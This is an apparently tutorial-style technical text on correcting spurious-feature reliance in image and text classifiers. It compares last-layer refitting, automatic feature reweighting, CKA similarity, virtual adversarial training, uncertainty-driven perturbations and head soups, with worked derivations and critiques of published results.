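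If the encoder has been fine-tuned, the balanced set should not come from the fine-tuning data. When Kirichenko and colleagues took it from the training set, worst-group accuracy was only 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. The source of the balanced set should matter less for an encoder that has never been trained on the task's labels.

Refitting the head can also fix only part of the problem. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, whereas people go by shape. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 goes by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its head on pictures with the texture removed raises this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raises it to 81.4%. Most of the improvement therefore required changing the encoder.

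### When no head is good enough

Sometimes the balanced refit fails because the encoder never learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The bottom picture determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% before the refit. Refitting the head on balanced data recovered high accuracy if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. If it showed a car or a truck, the refit did about as well as one on a network that had only learned to tell 0 from 1, which scored 61.4% (guessing gives 50%). When the digit disagreed with the label in 1% of the training images, the refit came close to the best possible accuracy even for cars and trucks.

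Noise is another cause of failure. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied it in a linear network with two layers. In the simplest version, the label is the core feature plus some noise, $y = x_1 + \varepsilon_{\text{core}}$. The spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label during training, $x_2 = y + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$, and pure noise afterwards, $x_2 = \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$. If the two noises have variances $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, the predictor with the lowest training error is

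$$\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

The noisier feature gets less weight. Suppose the encoder can represent only one feature and learns this mixture. A refitted head can only multiply it by a constant. If $\alpha$ is small, the constant has to be large to recover $x_1$, which also amplifies the noise in $x_2$.

For example, let $x_1$ have variance 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for the core noise and 0.3 for the spurious noise, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the best refitted head has an error 11% above the unavoidable minimum. Swapping the two noise levels makes $\alpha$ 0.1 and the error about six times the minimum. Ye and colleagues prove similar results for encoders with more features, but fewer features than inputs. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after refitting approaches at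 most $1 + \eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the minimum as training continues. If the core noise is much larger, the error stays far above the minimum.

They tested this on real images by flipping some labels in the training and refitting data while keeping the test labels correct. In Waterbirds, the spurious noise is 5%, meaning that the background disagrees with the bird in 5% of the training images. With no flipped labels, training the encoder on the task before refitting raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points compared with refitting on the pretrained encoder. With 10% of labels flipped, training lowered it by 5.5 points. The harm began at about 6% flipped labels, just above the spurious noise. On CelebA, the benefit of training shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

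When a refitted head performs poorly on a fine-tuned encoder, refitting it on the pretrained encoder can help explain why. If both do badly, the core feature was probably never linearly available. If the pretrained encoder does better, fine-tuning has made the feature harder to recover, and noisy labels are a likely reason.

Freeze then Train is a remedy for that second case. It runs principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using labels, on the pretrained features. It then freezes the leading components, typically a quarter to three quarters of the final number of features. A second copy of the encoder learns the remaining features from the labels, and the head uses both sets. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, this raised worst-group accuracy after refitting from 87.6% to 92.4%, at the cost of a network twice the size. However, a head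 on the frozen components alone scored 93.1%, so with labels that noisy there was no benefit in training the encoder at all. (These figures aren't comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, because Ye and colleagues grouped the images by background only.)

### Without a balanced set

Deep feature reweighting requires someone to identify and label the spurious feature. Several methods try to approximate a balanced set without those labels.

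Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the model's own mistakes. They train the network normally on 80% of the training data and refit the head on the other 20%. A network usually fits its own training examples almost perfectly, so it makes few informative mistakes there. On held-out examples, its mistakes are concentrated in the groups where the spurious feature misleads it. Each held-out example therefore gets a weight

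$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the mistakes count. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with a probability of 0.10 gets about 42 times the weight of one from the same class with a probability of 0.95. The new head minimises the weighted cross-entropy plus a penalty for moving away from the old head, which stops it from fitting the difficult examples at the expense of all the others.

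On Waterbirds this comes close to balancing the groups. At $\gamma = 4.4$ the two mismatched groups, about 5% of the images, get 46% of the total weight. Worst-group accuracy rises from 72.6% to 90.4%, compared with 92.9% for deep feature reweighting. On CelebA it rises from 47.2% to 82.0%, compared with 88.3%. The second-worst group in CelebA is fourteen times as large as the worst, so it gets most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find better weights from the original predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. With balanced weights, the same held-out data gave 86%.

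The method still uses some group labels to choose $\gamma$ and the strength of the penalty, but it can work with very few. On Waterbirds, five labelled examples were enough for nearly the full improvement. Deep feature reweighting overfitted those five and did worse than the original network.

Label noise is a risk here too, because a mislabelled example looks like one the model got wrong by relying on the spurious feature. Ye and colleagues tested an older method, Just Train Twice, which retrains the whole network with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.3% to 78.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 10%. They did not test automatic feature reweighting, which changes only the head but relies on the same signal.

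*Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) refits the head on held-out data with equal numbers from each class, ignoring the groups. The paper reports that this improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training data, and calls it a "free lunch". It also proposes SELF, which uses disagreement between predictions in place of group labels.

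*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), a later study with two of the same researchers, found a less surprising explanation. It varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training set and the held-out set, and compared each refitted network with one trained normally on all the data, including the held-out part. Refitting gave significant improvements only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Without class balancing, refitting made no clear difference or did harm on all four benchmarks, two of images and two of text. The image results were the same with a transformer in place of a ResNet.

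The earlier improvements had more ordinary causes. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the class-balancing method had damaged the original networks, so there was more to recover.

In CelebA, balancing the classes makes the groups somewhat more equal. About 15% of the people are blond, so giving both classes equal weight raises the share of blond men from 1% to roughly 3%, but blond women still outnumber them fourteen to one. The classes in MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, are already equal, so balancing them changes nothing, and refitting the head did worse than normal training.

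If a refit on balanced data fails, the encoder is probably the problem. A failed refit without group labels is weaker evidence of this, because the weights may not have balanced the groups and the encoder may still contain the core feature. A good result is informative in both cases, but measuring it requires some group-labelled test data.

### How far the encoder moves

CKA, the similarity score introduced earlier, gives a rough measure of how close fine-tuning stays to the pretrained encoder. To calculate it, take a few hundred images, compute their features with the pretrained encoder, and subtract each feature's average. Then calculate the dot product between the feature vectors of every pair of images, which gives a square table $K$. Do the same with the fine-tuned encoder to get a table $L$. In its linear form,

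$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Rotating the features or multiplying them all by the same constant doesn't change the score, because rotation leaves every dot product unchanged and the constant cancels out of the fraction.

The scores that Trivedi and colleagues measured differ most between the two methods on Living-17 and DomainNet:

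| Task | Pretraining | CKA after LP-FT | CKA after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | ImageNet, without labels | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| DomainNet | CLIP | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, without labels | 0.79 | 0.68 |

On CIFAR-10, the encoder changes a lot with either method, and plain fine-tuning did best on robustness and calibration. Living-17 is a subset of ImageNet, so the encoder had already been pretrained on its images and needed little adaptation.

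These are only three tasks, and one of them uses a different encoder, so they do not establish a cutoff. A small enough learning rate gives a CKA near 1 on any task, so it makes sense to choose the rate by validation accuracy before measuring CKA.

CKA can be high even when something important has changed. Suppose an encoder has 100 uncorrelated features of equal size and fine-tuning erases one. CKA is still 0.995, even if the lost feature was the core one. Repeating the balanced refit after fine-tuning would reveal the loss.

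### Choosing between refitting, a modified probe and fine-tuning

If a balanced set is available and the pretrained encoder already does well on it, as on Waterbirds, the simplest choice is to refit the head on that set and stop there. A modified probe would be a less direct way to pursue the same goal.

If the balanced refit helps but leaves a gap, as on CelebA, the encoder has to change. One option is to fine-tune first and refit the head afterwards, which raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 73.1% to 88.3%. Because the refit comes last, no later training can undo the correction. With enough group labels, this is probably worth trying before a modified probe.

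Fine-tuning right away is reasonable if the pretrained encoder fails the balanced refit altogether, or if a trial run of LP-FT moves the encoder as far as it does on CIFAR-10. In either case the starting head has less influence on the result, and after a failed refit there is no good head to start from. Repeating the balanced refit on the fine-tuned encoder can show whether the core feature has become available.

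Modified probes are therefore still useful when a balanced set is missing or too small to fit a head, the encoder seems to represent the core feature, and LP-FT stays close to its starting point. Evidence that the encoder represents the core feature then has to come from less demanding tests, such as removing the suspected spurious feature from the inputs or testing a reweighted head on a few hundred group-labelled examples. If nobody knows what the spurious feature might be, these tests are unavailable too, and using a modified probe relies on the untested assumption that the simple features are the misleading ones.

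## Fitting the head on perturbed features

Two of the modified probes that Trivedi and colleagues propose train the head on feature vectors shifted by a small, deliberately chosen amount. The hope is that a head which still predicts well after the shift does not depend on a fragile simple feature. Because the encoder stays frozen, both methods can work on stored feature vectors, as deep feature reweighting does. (Random crops and colour changes alter the features, so using them means storing several versions of each image.)

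With a linear head and two classes, the shift each method looks for has a simple formula. These formulas can be used to check whether the methods really favour complex features.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, proposed penalising a model when a small change to its input changes its predictions a lot. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of class probabilities,

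$$\text{KL}[p, q] = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. If $g(h)$ stands for the probabilities that the head predicts from features $h$, the loss for a probe with virtual adversarial training (VAT) is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(g(h), y) + \alpha\, \text{KL}[g(h),\, g(h+\delta)], \qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \text{KL}[g(h),\, g(h+\delta)]$$

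The budget $\epsilon$ limits the length of the perturbation $\delta$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Trivedi and colleagues print this loss with no sign in front of $\alpha$. The sign should be a plus, as in the full objective in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), because a minus would lower the loss when the perturbation changes the head's predictions.

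A training step on a batch of stored features goes as follows:

1. Compute the current predictions $g(h)$ and hold them constant for the rest of the step.
2. Draw a random direction $d$ of length 1 for each example. Compute the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the perturbation, at a very small perturbation along $d$.
3. Rescale that gradient to length $\epsilon$ and use it as $\delta$.
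4. Compute the predictions at $h + \delta$ and the loss above.
5. Update the head by gradient descent, treating $\delta$ as a constant.

The random start is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$, so its gradient there is zero. Repeating step 2 from the new direction gives a better approximation to the worst direction, but Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough. They also tried including $\delta$'s dependence on the model in the gradient, but this dependence was so volatile that ignoring it worked better. Holding the clean predictions constant improved results further. The penalty requires up to three forward and backward passes per update for a whole network, but with a linear head each pass is a single matrix multiplication.

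Trivedi and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They do not state the $\epsilon$ they used for VAT or the number of rounds. They trained the probe for 200 passes over the data with a learning rate of 30, the same as for an ordinary probe. In their 2017 experiments, Miyato and colleagues instead fixed $\alpha$ at 1 and tuned only $\epsilon$.

### VAT with a linear head

With two classes, the score is again $s = v \cdot h$ and the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A perturbation changes the score by $t = v \cdot \delta$ and the probability to $q = 1/(1+e^{-(s+t)})$. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to $t$ is $q - p$. This is zero at $t = 0$ and grows at the rate $p(1-p)$, so for small changes

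$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, (v \cdot \delta)^2$$

Among all perturbations of length $\epsilon$, those pointing along $v$ or directly against it change the score most, by $\epsilon\lVert v\rVert$. The VAT penalty is therefore roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\, \epsilon^2\, p(1-p)\, \lVert v\rVert^2$$

Miyato and colleagues give the same expression for logistic regression. The gradient in step 2 always lies along $v$ here, so one round finds the worst direction exactly. With more classes, the worst direction depends on which classes are plausible. If classes $a$ and $b$ share nearly all the probability, it lies along $w_a - w_b$, the difference between their weight vectors.

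So VAT on a linear head is close to weight decay, the standard penalty on the squared length of the weights. One difference is the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one made with 99% confidence, so the VAT penalty comes mostly from examples near the decision boundary. Once $p$ passes about 0.92 for an example, scaling up all the weights lowers its penalty, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $\lVert v\rVert^2$ grows.

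The formula distinguishes features by size, not complexity. To contribute 3 to the score, a background feature of size 3 needs a weight of 1, while a shape feature of size 1 needs a weight of 3, which adds nine times as much to $\lVert v\rVert^2$. VAT therefore favours simple features if they tend to be larger in a pretrained encoder.

The early evidence for VAT does not carry over to a linear head. Miyato and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on 16 points arranged in curved shapes. Weight decay gave plainly wrong boundaries, while VAT gave the intended ones. VAT influences where a network's boundary bends, but a linear head's boundary is flat under either penalty.

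The approximation requires $\epsilon\lVert v\rVert$ to be small, which it may not have been in practice. With $p = 0.9$, $\lVert v\rVert = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the divergence is about 0.002, and weighting it by $\alpha = 0.01$ would make its effect unnoticeable. Yet the probe's ID accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 89.8% when $\alpha$ rose from 0.001 to 0.01, so the perturbations were probably large enough to reverse some predictions. For a confident prediction, the divergence is then about $\epsilon\lVert v\rVert - |s|$ when this difference is well above zero, and close to zero when the difference is well below zero. Since $|s|/\lVert v\rVert$ is the example's distance from the boundary, VAT with such large perturbations pushes the boundary away from any example closer to it than $\epsilon$.

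It does so whether or not the prediction is correct, because the penalty never uses the label. If the head confidently classifies a cow on sand as a camel, the penalty discourages moving the boundary past that example, and only the cross-entropy term counteracts this.

### Uncertainty-driven perturbation

The second method starts from a weakness of ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs an example to increase its loss and then trains on it with the original label. The loss keeps rising after the example has crossed into the other class's territory, so a large budget produces training examples with wrong labels. A small budget avoids this but does little where the classes are far apart. Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, proposed increasing the model's uncertainty instead, which they measure by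 the entropy of its predictions:

$$\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary, where both have probability one half. An uncertainty-driven perturbation (UDP) therefore moves an example towards the boundary and stops there, however large the budget. On a two-dimensional dataset where the gap between the classes widens from one end to the other, Pagliardini and colleagues found that training with UDP placed the boundary close to the middle of the gap. Adversarial training with half the budget misclassified examples at the narrow end.

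On stored features the perturbation is

$$\delta_u = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{H}(g(h + \delta))$$

Trivedi and colleagues print $\mathcal{H}(g(h) + \delta)$, which closes the bracket too early. As printed, the formula adds the perturbation to the head's output, where its effect would not depend on the head's weights. In the original method, Pagliardini and colleagues add $\delta$ to the encoder's output before it enters the classifier, which supports the corrected formula, $\mathcal{H}(g(h + \delta))$.

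Their algorithm, applied to a frozen encoder, has these steps:

1. Start each perturbation at zero and choose a random number of inner steps, up to a maximum.
2. At each inner step, compute the entropy at $h + \delta$ and its gradient, and move $\delta$ a short way in the direction that increases entropy.
3. If $\delta$ exceeds the budget, bring it back to the limit.
4. Update the head on the cross-entropy loss at $h + \delta$, with the true label.

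UDP can start from zero because the gradient of the entropy vanishes only on the boundary or in the limit of complete confidence. Taking a random number of steps spreads the perturbed examples between their original positions and the boundary. A variant of step 4 fits the head by minimising the loss on the clean example plus a weighted loss on the perturbed one.

Trivedi and colleagues do not say which version of step 4 they used or how many inner steps they took. They tried budgets of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1. Their formula limits the length of $\delta$, while Pagliardini and colleagues limit the change in each coordinate separately. This difference affects the choice between features.

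### UDP with a linear head

The derivative of the entropy with respect to a two-class score $s$ is $-s\,p(1-p)$, so its gradient with respect to the features is $-s\,p(1-p)\,v$. This gradient points against $v$ when the score is positive and along $v$ when it is negative. Either way, UDP shrinks the score's magnitude by $\epsilon\lVert v\rVert$, or to zero if the example is closer to the boundary than $\epsilon$.

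UDP moves examples toward the decision boundary. This reduces the margin of a correctly classified example and makes it harder, but it makes a misclassified example easier, because the boundary lies between that example and the correct side. An adversarial perturbation would move the misclassified example further from the boundary and increase its loss. UDP therefore reduces the influence of the examples that could correct a reliance on the background.

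In the earlier example of cows and camels, suppose each animal has one background feature and one shape feature. Multiplying every camel's features by −1 makes a positive score correct for both animals. In these label-signed features, an animal in its usual place is $(3, 1)$, with background first, and an animal in the wrong place is $(-3, 1)$. These numbers are invented, and 5% of the animals are in the wrong place.

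Partway through training, the head might be $v = (0.9, 0.3)$. The influence of a group on the next update is its share of the data multiplied by the error in its predicted probability. With a UDP budget of 0.5, the two groups compare as follows:

| | Usual place (95%) | Wrong place (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score without perturbation | 3.0 | −2.4 |
| Influence without perturbation | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Score with UDP | 2.5 | −1.9 |
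| Influence with UDP | 0.070 | 0.044 |

Without perturbation, the few animals in the wrong place have as much influence as all the others combined, because the head is very wrong about them. With UDP, the others combined have 1.6 times as much influence as those few. An update with a step size of 1 then moves the score of an animal in the wrong place from −2.4 to −2.5, further from correct, while the same update without perturbation moves it to −2.3.

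### Margins and complex features

Trivedi and colleagues justify UDP because it tends to produce a large margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. They argue that to achieve the maximum margin, "the model will necessarily learn more complex features". This is true of some of the data Shah and colleagues constructed, where the gap between the classes is narrow along the linear coordinate and a boundary that also uses the slabs can stay further from every point. Pagliardini and colleagues trained networks on a two-dimensional dataset of this kind, and only UDP came close to the maximum-margin boundary.

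In the cow example, the largest-margin head depends on the training data. If every animal is in its usual place, the only label-signed example is $(3, 1)$. For a head $v$ of length 1, the margin is the score $v \cdot (3, 1)$, which is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as the example. The largest-margin head is therefore proportional to $(3, 1)$, as in the earlier regression example where background and shape always agreed, and its margin at length 1 is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. For an animal in the wrong place, the head $(3, 1)$ gives a score of $-9 + 1 = -8$.

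UDP does not change this result. As long as every example is further than $\epsilon$ from the boundary, the perturbation subtracts the same $\epsilon$ from every margin, so the head that had the largest margin still has it. VAT would not help either, even with added unlabelled photographs of animals in the wrong place, which its penalty can use. The head gives the correct class a probability of about 0.0003 on these photographs, so $p(1-p)$ is almost zero and they add almost nothing to the penalty.

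Suppose the training data also includes animals in the wrong place. For a head $(a, b)$, the two scores are $3a + b$ and $-3a + b$, and the smaller is $b - 3|a|$. Among heads of length 1, this is largest for $(0, 1)$, which ignores the background and has a margin of 1. A single animal in the wrong place is enough to change which head has the largest margin, because the margin depends only on the nearest examples, not on how many there are.

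However, an ordinary probe also finds this head if it trains for long enough. As Pagliardini and colleagues point out, stochastic gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin classifier when a linear model can separate the classes. With 5% of the animals in the wrong place, the probe's background weight settles at about 0.49 while its shape weight keeps growing. Once the shape weight is more than three times the background weight, the probe classifies the misplaced animals correctly. VAT and UDP can only change how quickly this happens, although a strong penalty can prevent it. If $\alpha\epsilon^2$ is large enough, VAT keeps the head small and pointing roughly along the average example, $(2.7, 1)$, and a head in that direction misclassifies every misplaced animal.

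A very large UDP budget leads to the same head. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{10}$, the perturbation can place every example exactly on the boundary. The head starts at zero, and the first update points it along the average example. After that, the perturbed examples average to zero and each has a predicted probability of one half. The updates therefore cancel, and the head never changes direction.

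The scale of the features matters as much as the counterexamples do. Suppose the shape feature has size $k$ instead of 1 and every training animal is again in its usual place. The largest-margin head is then proportional to $(3, k)$, and its score for an animal in the wrong place is $k^2 - 9$. The head therefore classifies that animal correctly only if $k > 3$, meaning the encoder happens to represent shape on a larger scale than the background. If both features are first rescaled to the same size, the score is zero. With a separate limit on each coordinate, as in the original UDP, the largest-margin head for $(3, 1)$ is $(1, 0)$, which ignores shape.

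So a large margin makes a linear head use the core feature only if the training data contain counterexamples or the encoder makes that feature large. The feature's complexity has no direct effect. Because the example has no noise, it may understate how much smoothing can help a head that has overfitted thousands of noisy features, but that would be a benefit of regularisation in general.

Pagliardini and colleagues' theorem about UDP does not fill this gap. It covers two classes on a single axis and shows that, whatever the budget, the boundary tends on average to move towards the middle. With only one feature, the model has no choice between simple and complex ones.

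Their experiments are more encouraging, but in all of them the encoder trains along with the classifier. In one, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them and fitted new classifiers for CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes. Features from UDP training gave 45.3% to 45.7% accuracy, compared with 42.5% from ordinary training and at most 43.3% from adversarial training. They take this as a sign of reduced simplicity bias, since a network with more varied features should be more useful for new classes. In another, they trained on 5% of CIFAR-10 and perturbed the features inside the network rather than the pixels. Accuracy rose from 48.2% to about 53%, while loss-driven perturbations lowered it to 37.3%. These gains may not carry over to a modified probe, because its encoder cannot learn new features in response to the perturbations.

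### The CIFAR-10 sweep

Trivedi and colleagues report how perturbation size affects CIFAR-10 models before and after fine-tuning. The encoder is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo-V2, a method that needs no labels. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the average of the accuracies on STL-10 and CIFAR-10.1.

| Head | Probe, ID | Probe, OOD | After fine-tuning, ID | After fine-tuning, OOD |
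|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4% | 81.9% | 94.4% | 86.8% |
| UDP, ε = 0.005 | 91.3% | 83.3% | 94.6% | 88.6% |
| UDP, ε = 0.01 | 90.3% | 83.6% | 94.5% | 88.7% |
| UDP, ε = 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 88.5% |
| UDP, ε = 0.1 | 85.7% | 80.1% | 94.4% | 88.4% |
| VAT, α = 0.001 | 91.9% | 82.8% | – | – |
| VAT, α = 0.01 | 89.8% | 82.5% | – | – |

They give only one fine-tuned result for VAT, without its $\alpha$: 96.1% ID and 89.0% OOD.

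Raising the UDP budget from 0.005 to 0.1 lowers the probe's ID accuracy by 5.6 points, but it lowers OOD accuracy after fine-tuning by only 0.3 points before rounding. With the largest budget, the probe has lower ID and OOD accuracy than an ordinary probe, yet fine-tuning from it gives higher OOD accuracy. The probe's own accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its value as a starting point, at least on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning changes the encoder greatly.

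The loss of probe accuracy at large budgets is consistent with UDP pulling the head towards the average example of each class. It is harder to explain why every budget helps by nearly the same amount after fine-tuning. If the benefit came from using more complex features, it would probably vary with the strength of the perturbation.

Lower confidence is another possible explanation. The probe's calibration error on OOD data falls steadily from 0.13 for the ordinary probe to 0.05 at the largest budget. After fine-tuning, the error still falls as the budget grows, from 0.11 to 0.06. So the budget has a lasting effect on how confident the network is, but hardly any on which answers it gets right. Weight decay or scaling the head down would also lower confidence, but Trivedi and colleagues do not report results for an ordinary probe treated in either way, which would be a useful comparison.

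The differences between budgets are too small to rank them. Each figure is an average over three runs, with no indication of how much the runs varied. The main CIFAR-10 results also seem to mix budgets, since the figures for the UDP probe match those for a budget of 0.01 and the figures for the fine-tuned network match those for 0.02.

A second sweep on CIFAR-10 used a larger encoder, a ResNet-101 pretrained with SimCLR, another method that needs no labels. Raising the perturbation budget from 0.005 to 0.1 lowered the probe's ID accuracy only from 93.0% to 92.4%. OOD accuracy after fine-tuning was 93.9% from an ordinary probe, 93.0% with a budget of 0.005 and 94.2% with 0.1. The smaller budgets were slightly worse than no perturbation, and the largest was the best. A plausible reason for the difference between the two sweeps is that the encoders produce features on different scales, so 0.1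 is a large shift for one and a small shift for the other.

### Choosing the budget

Trivedi and colleagues tuned each method's settings on ID validation data. This is a fair way to compare methods because it does not use the OOD test data. But ID validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so tuning on them can favour a head that relies on the background. If a stronger perturbation did reduce that reliance, tuning this way could select the weakest perturbation.

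A small validation set with group labels avoids the problem, though VAT and UDP may need more labels than the few that were enough for automatic feature reweighting.

Without group labels, one option is to use the largest budget that lowers the probe's ID accuracy by no more than, say, one point. On the first CIFAR-10 sweep this rule gives 0.005, which is about as good as any other budget after fine-tuning. On the second it gives 0.1, the best budget. On Living-17 it also gives 0.1, where OOD accuracy after fine-tuning is 82.5%, compared with 82.6% from an ordinary probe. This check was made afterwards on published test figures, and neither dataset has a known shortcut that reverses, so it indicates only that the rule would have done little harm.

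The range of budgets to try should depend on the encoder. After fitting an ordinary probe, one can compute each training example's distance from the boundary between its two highest-scoring classes, $(z_a - z_b)/\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert$. A budget of a hundredth of the median distance will do very little. With a budget above the median, UDP could move about half of the examples to the boundary, at which point the head starts to follow class averages. Budgets between these two are worth trying. When expressed as fractions of the median distance, they can be compared across encoders, unlike a fixed value such as 0.1.

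For VAT, there is little reason to search over both $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, because only the product $\alpha\epsilon^2$ matters as long as the perturbations are small. Doubling $\epsilon$ then has the same effect as quadrupling $\alpha$, and the hundredfold range of $\alpha$ that Trivedi and colleagues tried corresponds to a tenfold range of $\epsilon$. It is easier to fix $\alpha$ at 1, as Miyato and colleagues did, and vary $\epsilon$, which can be compared with the distances above.

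## Making the head use more features

VAT and UDP perturb the features but do not control how many of them the head uses. Other methods directly increase that number, so that the head's predictions depend less on any one feature. These methods include averaging several heads, training heads that must differ from one another, and penalising heads whose scores discard too much of the feature vector.

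### Head soup

The remaining modified probe that Trivedi and colleagues propose is a head soup. They fit 5, 10 or 20 sparse linear heads on the frozen features, where "sparse" means that many of a head's weights are zero. Fine-tuning then starts from the average of the heads' weights. For $k$ heads $g_1, \dots, g_k$ the loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L_{\text{CE}}(g_i(h), y)$$

For linear heads, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. If head $i$ scores class $c$ as $w_c^i \cdot h + b_c^i$, then

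$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(w_c^i \cdot h + b_c^i\right) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_c^i\right)\cdot h + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i b_c^i$$

A head soup is therefore an ensemble that takes no more compute to run than a single head. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the soup's loss on any dataset is at most the average loss of its members.

Averaging heads helps only if they differ. The joint loss does not make them differ, because each of its terms involves only one head. Different random starting weights have little lasting effect either. Cross-entropy is convex in the weights of a linear head, and weight decay makes it strictly convex, so twenty full heads trained to convergence by gradient descent would all reach the same solution. Without weight decay, heads that can separate the classes still all approach the same maximum-margin direction. The remaining possible sources of difference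 are early stopping and sparsity. Early stopping preserves some of each head's random starting weights, so the heads differ somewhat, but it does not encourage the use of different features.

Sparsity could provide such a reason. Trivedi and colleagues want the heads to rely on disjoint sets of features, but they do not state how they make the heads sparse. The method matters because an L1 penalty can make all the heads identical again. In the cows and camels example, suppose every training animal is in its usual place, so the label-signed features are always $(3, 1)$, with background first. An L1 penalty then makes every head use only the background, because a unit of weight there adds three times as much to the score as a unit on the other feature.

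Random masks work better in this example. If half the heads receive only the background and half only the shape, and each head scores 4 in training, the average head is about $(0.67, 2)$. It scores 0 on an animal in the wrong place, $(-3, 1)$, whereas a single maximum-margin head that also scores 4 in training would score −3.2. But masks stop working if the background is spread over many features. If ten features carry it and each head keeps a random half of all features, only about one head in a thousand receives none of the background features.

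### The effect of soup size

The table shows accuracy for each soup size, using the same encoder for both datasets.

| Head | CIFAR-10 probe, ID | CIFAR-10 probe, OOD | CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, OOD | Living-17 probe, ID | Living-17 probe, OOD | Living-17 after fine-tuning, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4% | 81.9% | 86.8% | 95.2% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Soup of 5 | 91.1% | 83.5% | 88.3% | 94.4% | 80.0% | 81.6% |
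| Soup of 10 | 91.3% | 83.6% | 88.6% | 93.7% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Soup of 20 | 90.5% | 83.5% | 88.9% | 93.0% | 78.4% | 81.7% |

On CIFAR-10, soups improve OOD accuracy after fine-tuning by about two points, almost exactly as much as UDP did at every budget. With the larger ResNet-101 encoder, the improvement is at most 0.3 points. On Living-17, larger soups make the probe steadily worse, and fine-tuning recovers most but not all of the loss.

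The decline on Living-17 is odd, because a soup of twenty heads is also an average of soups of five, so by convexity its expected loss should be no higher than theirs. The individual heads must therefore be getting worse as their number grows. One cause may be the factor $1/k$ in the joint loss, which divides each head's gradient by $k$. Trivedi and colleagues appear to have kept the learning rate of the ordinary probe, so with plain gradient descent each of twenty heads would learn at a twentieth of the usual speed. Alternatively, the heads may split the features among themselves, so that each head in a larger soup uses fewer.

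Either explanation would fit the rise in calibration error on ID data, from 0.07 for the ordinary Living-17 probe to 0.19 for the soup of twenty. Undertrained heads have small weights, so they tend to be underconfident. Training a single ordinary head at a twentieth of the learning rate would help separate the two explanations, but Trivedi and colleagues do not report this. Some of the improvement on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from shorter training rather than a wider choice of features.

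### Heads that must differ

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained up to 96 classifiers in parallel and penalised pairs that relied on the same features. To measure what a classifier relies on, they take the gradient of its highest class score, $g^\star$, with respect to the features. This gradient shows how much a small change in each feature would change the score. The full loss is

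$$\sum_i L_{\text{CE}}(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j}\sum_n \nabla_h g_i^\star(h_n)\cdot\nabla_h g_j^\star(h_n)$$

where $n$ runs over the training examples. Their classifiers are small networks with hidden layers. With linear heads, the gradient for class $c$ is simply $w_c$, so the penalty is the dot product of the two heads' weight vectors.

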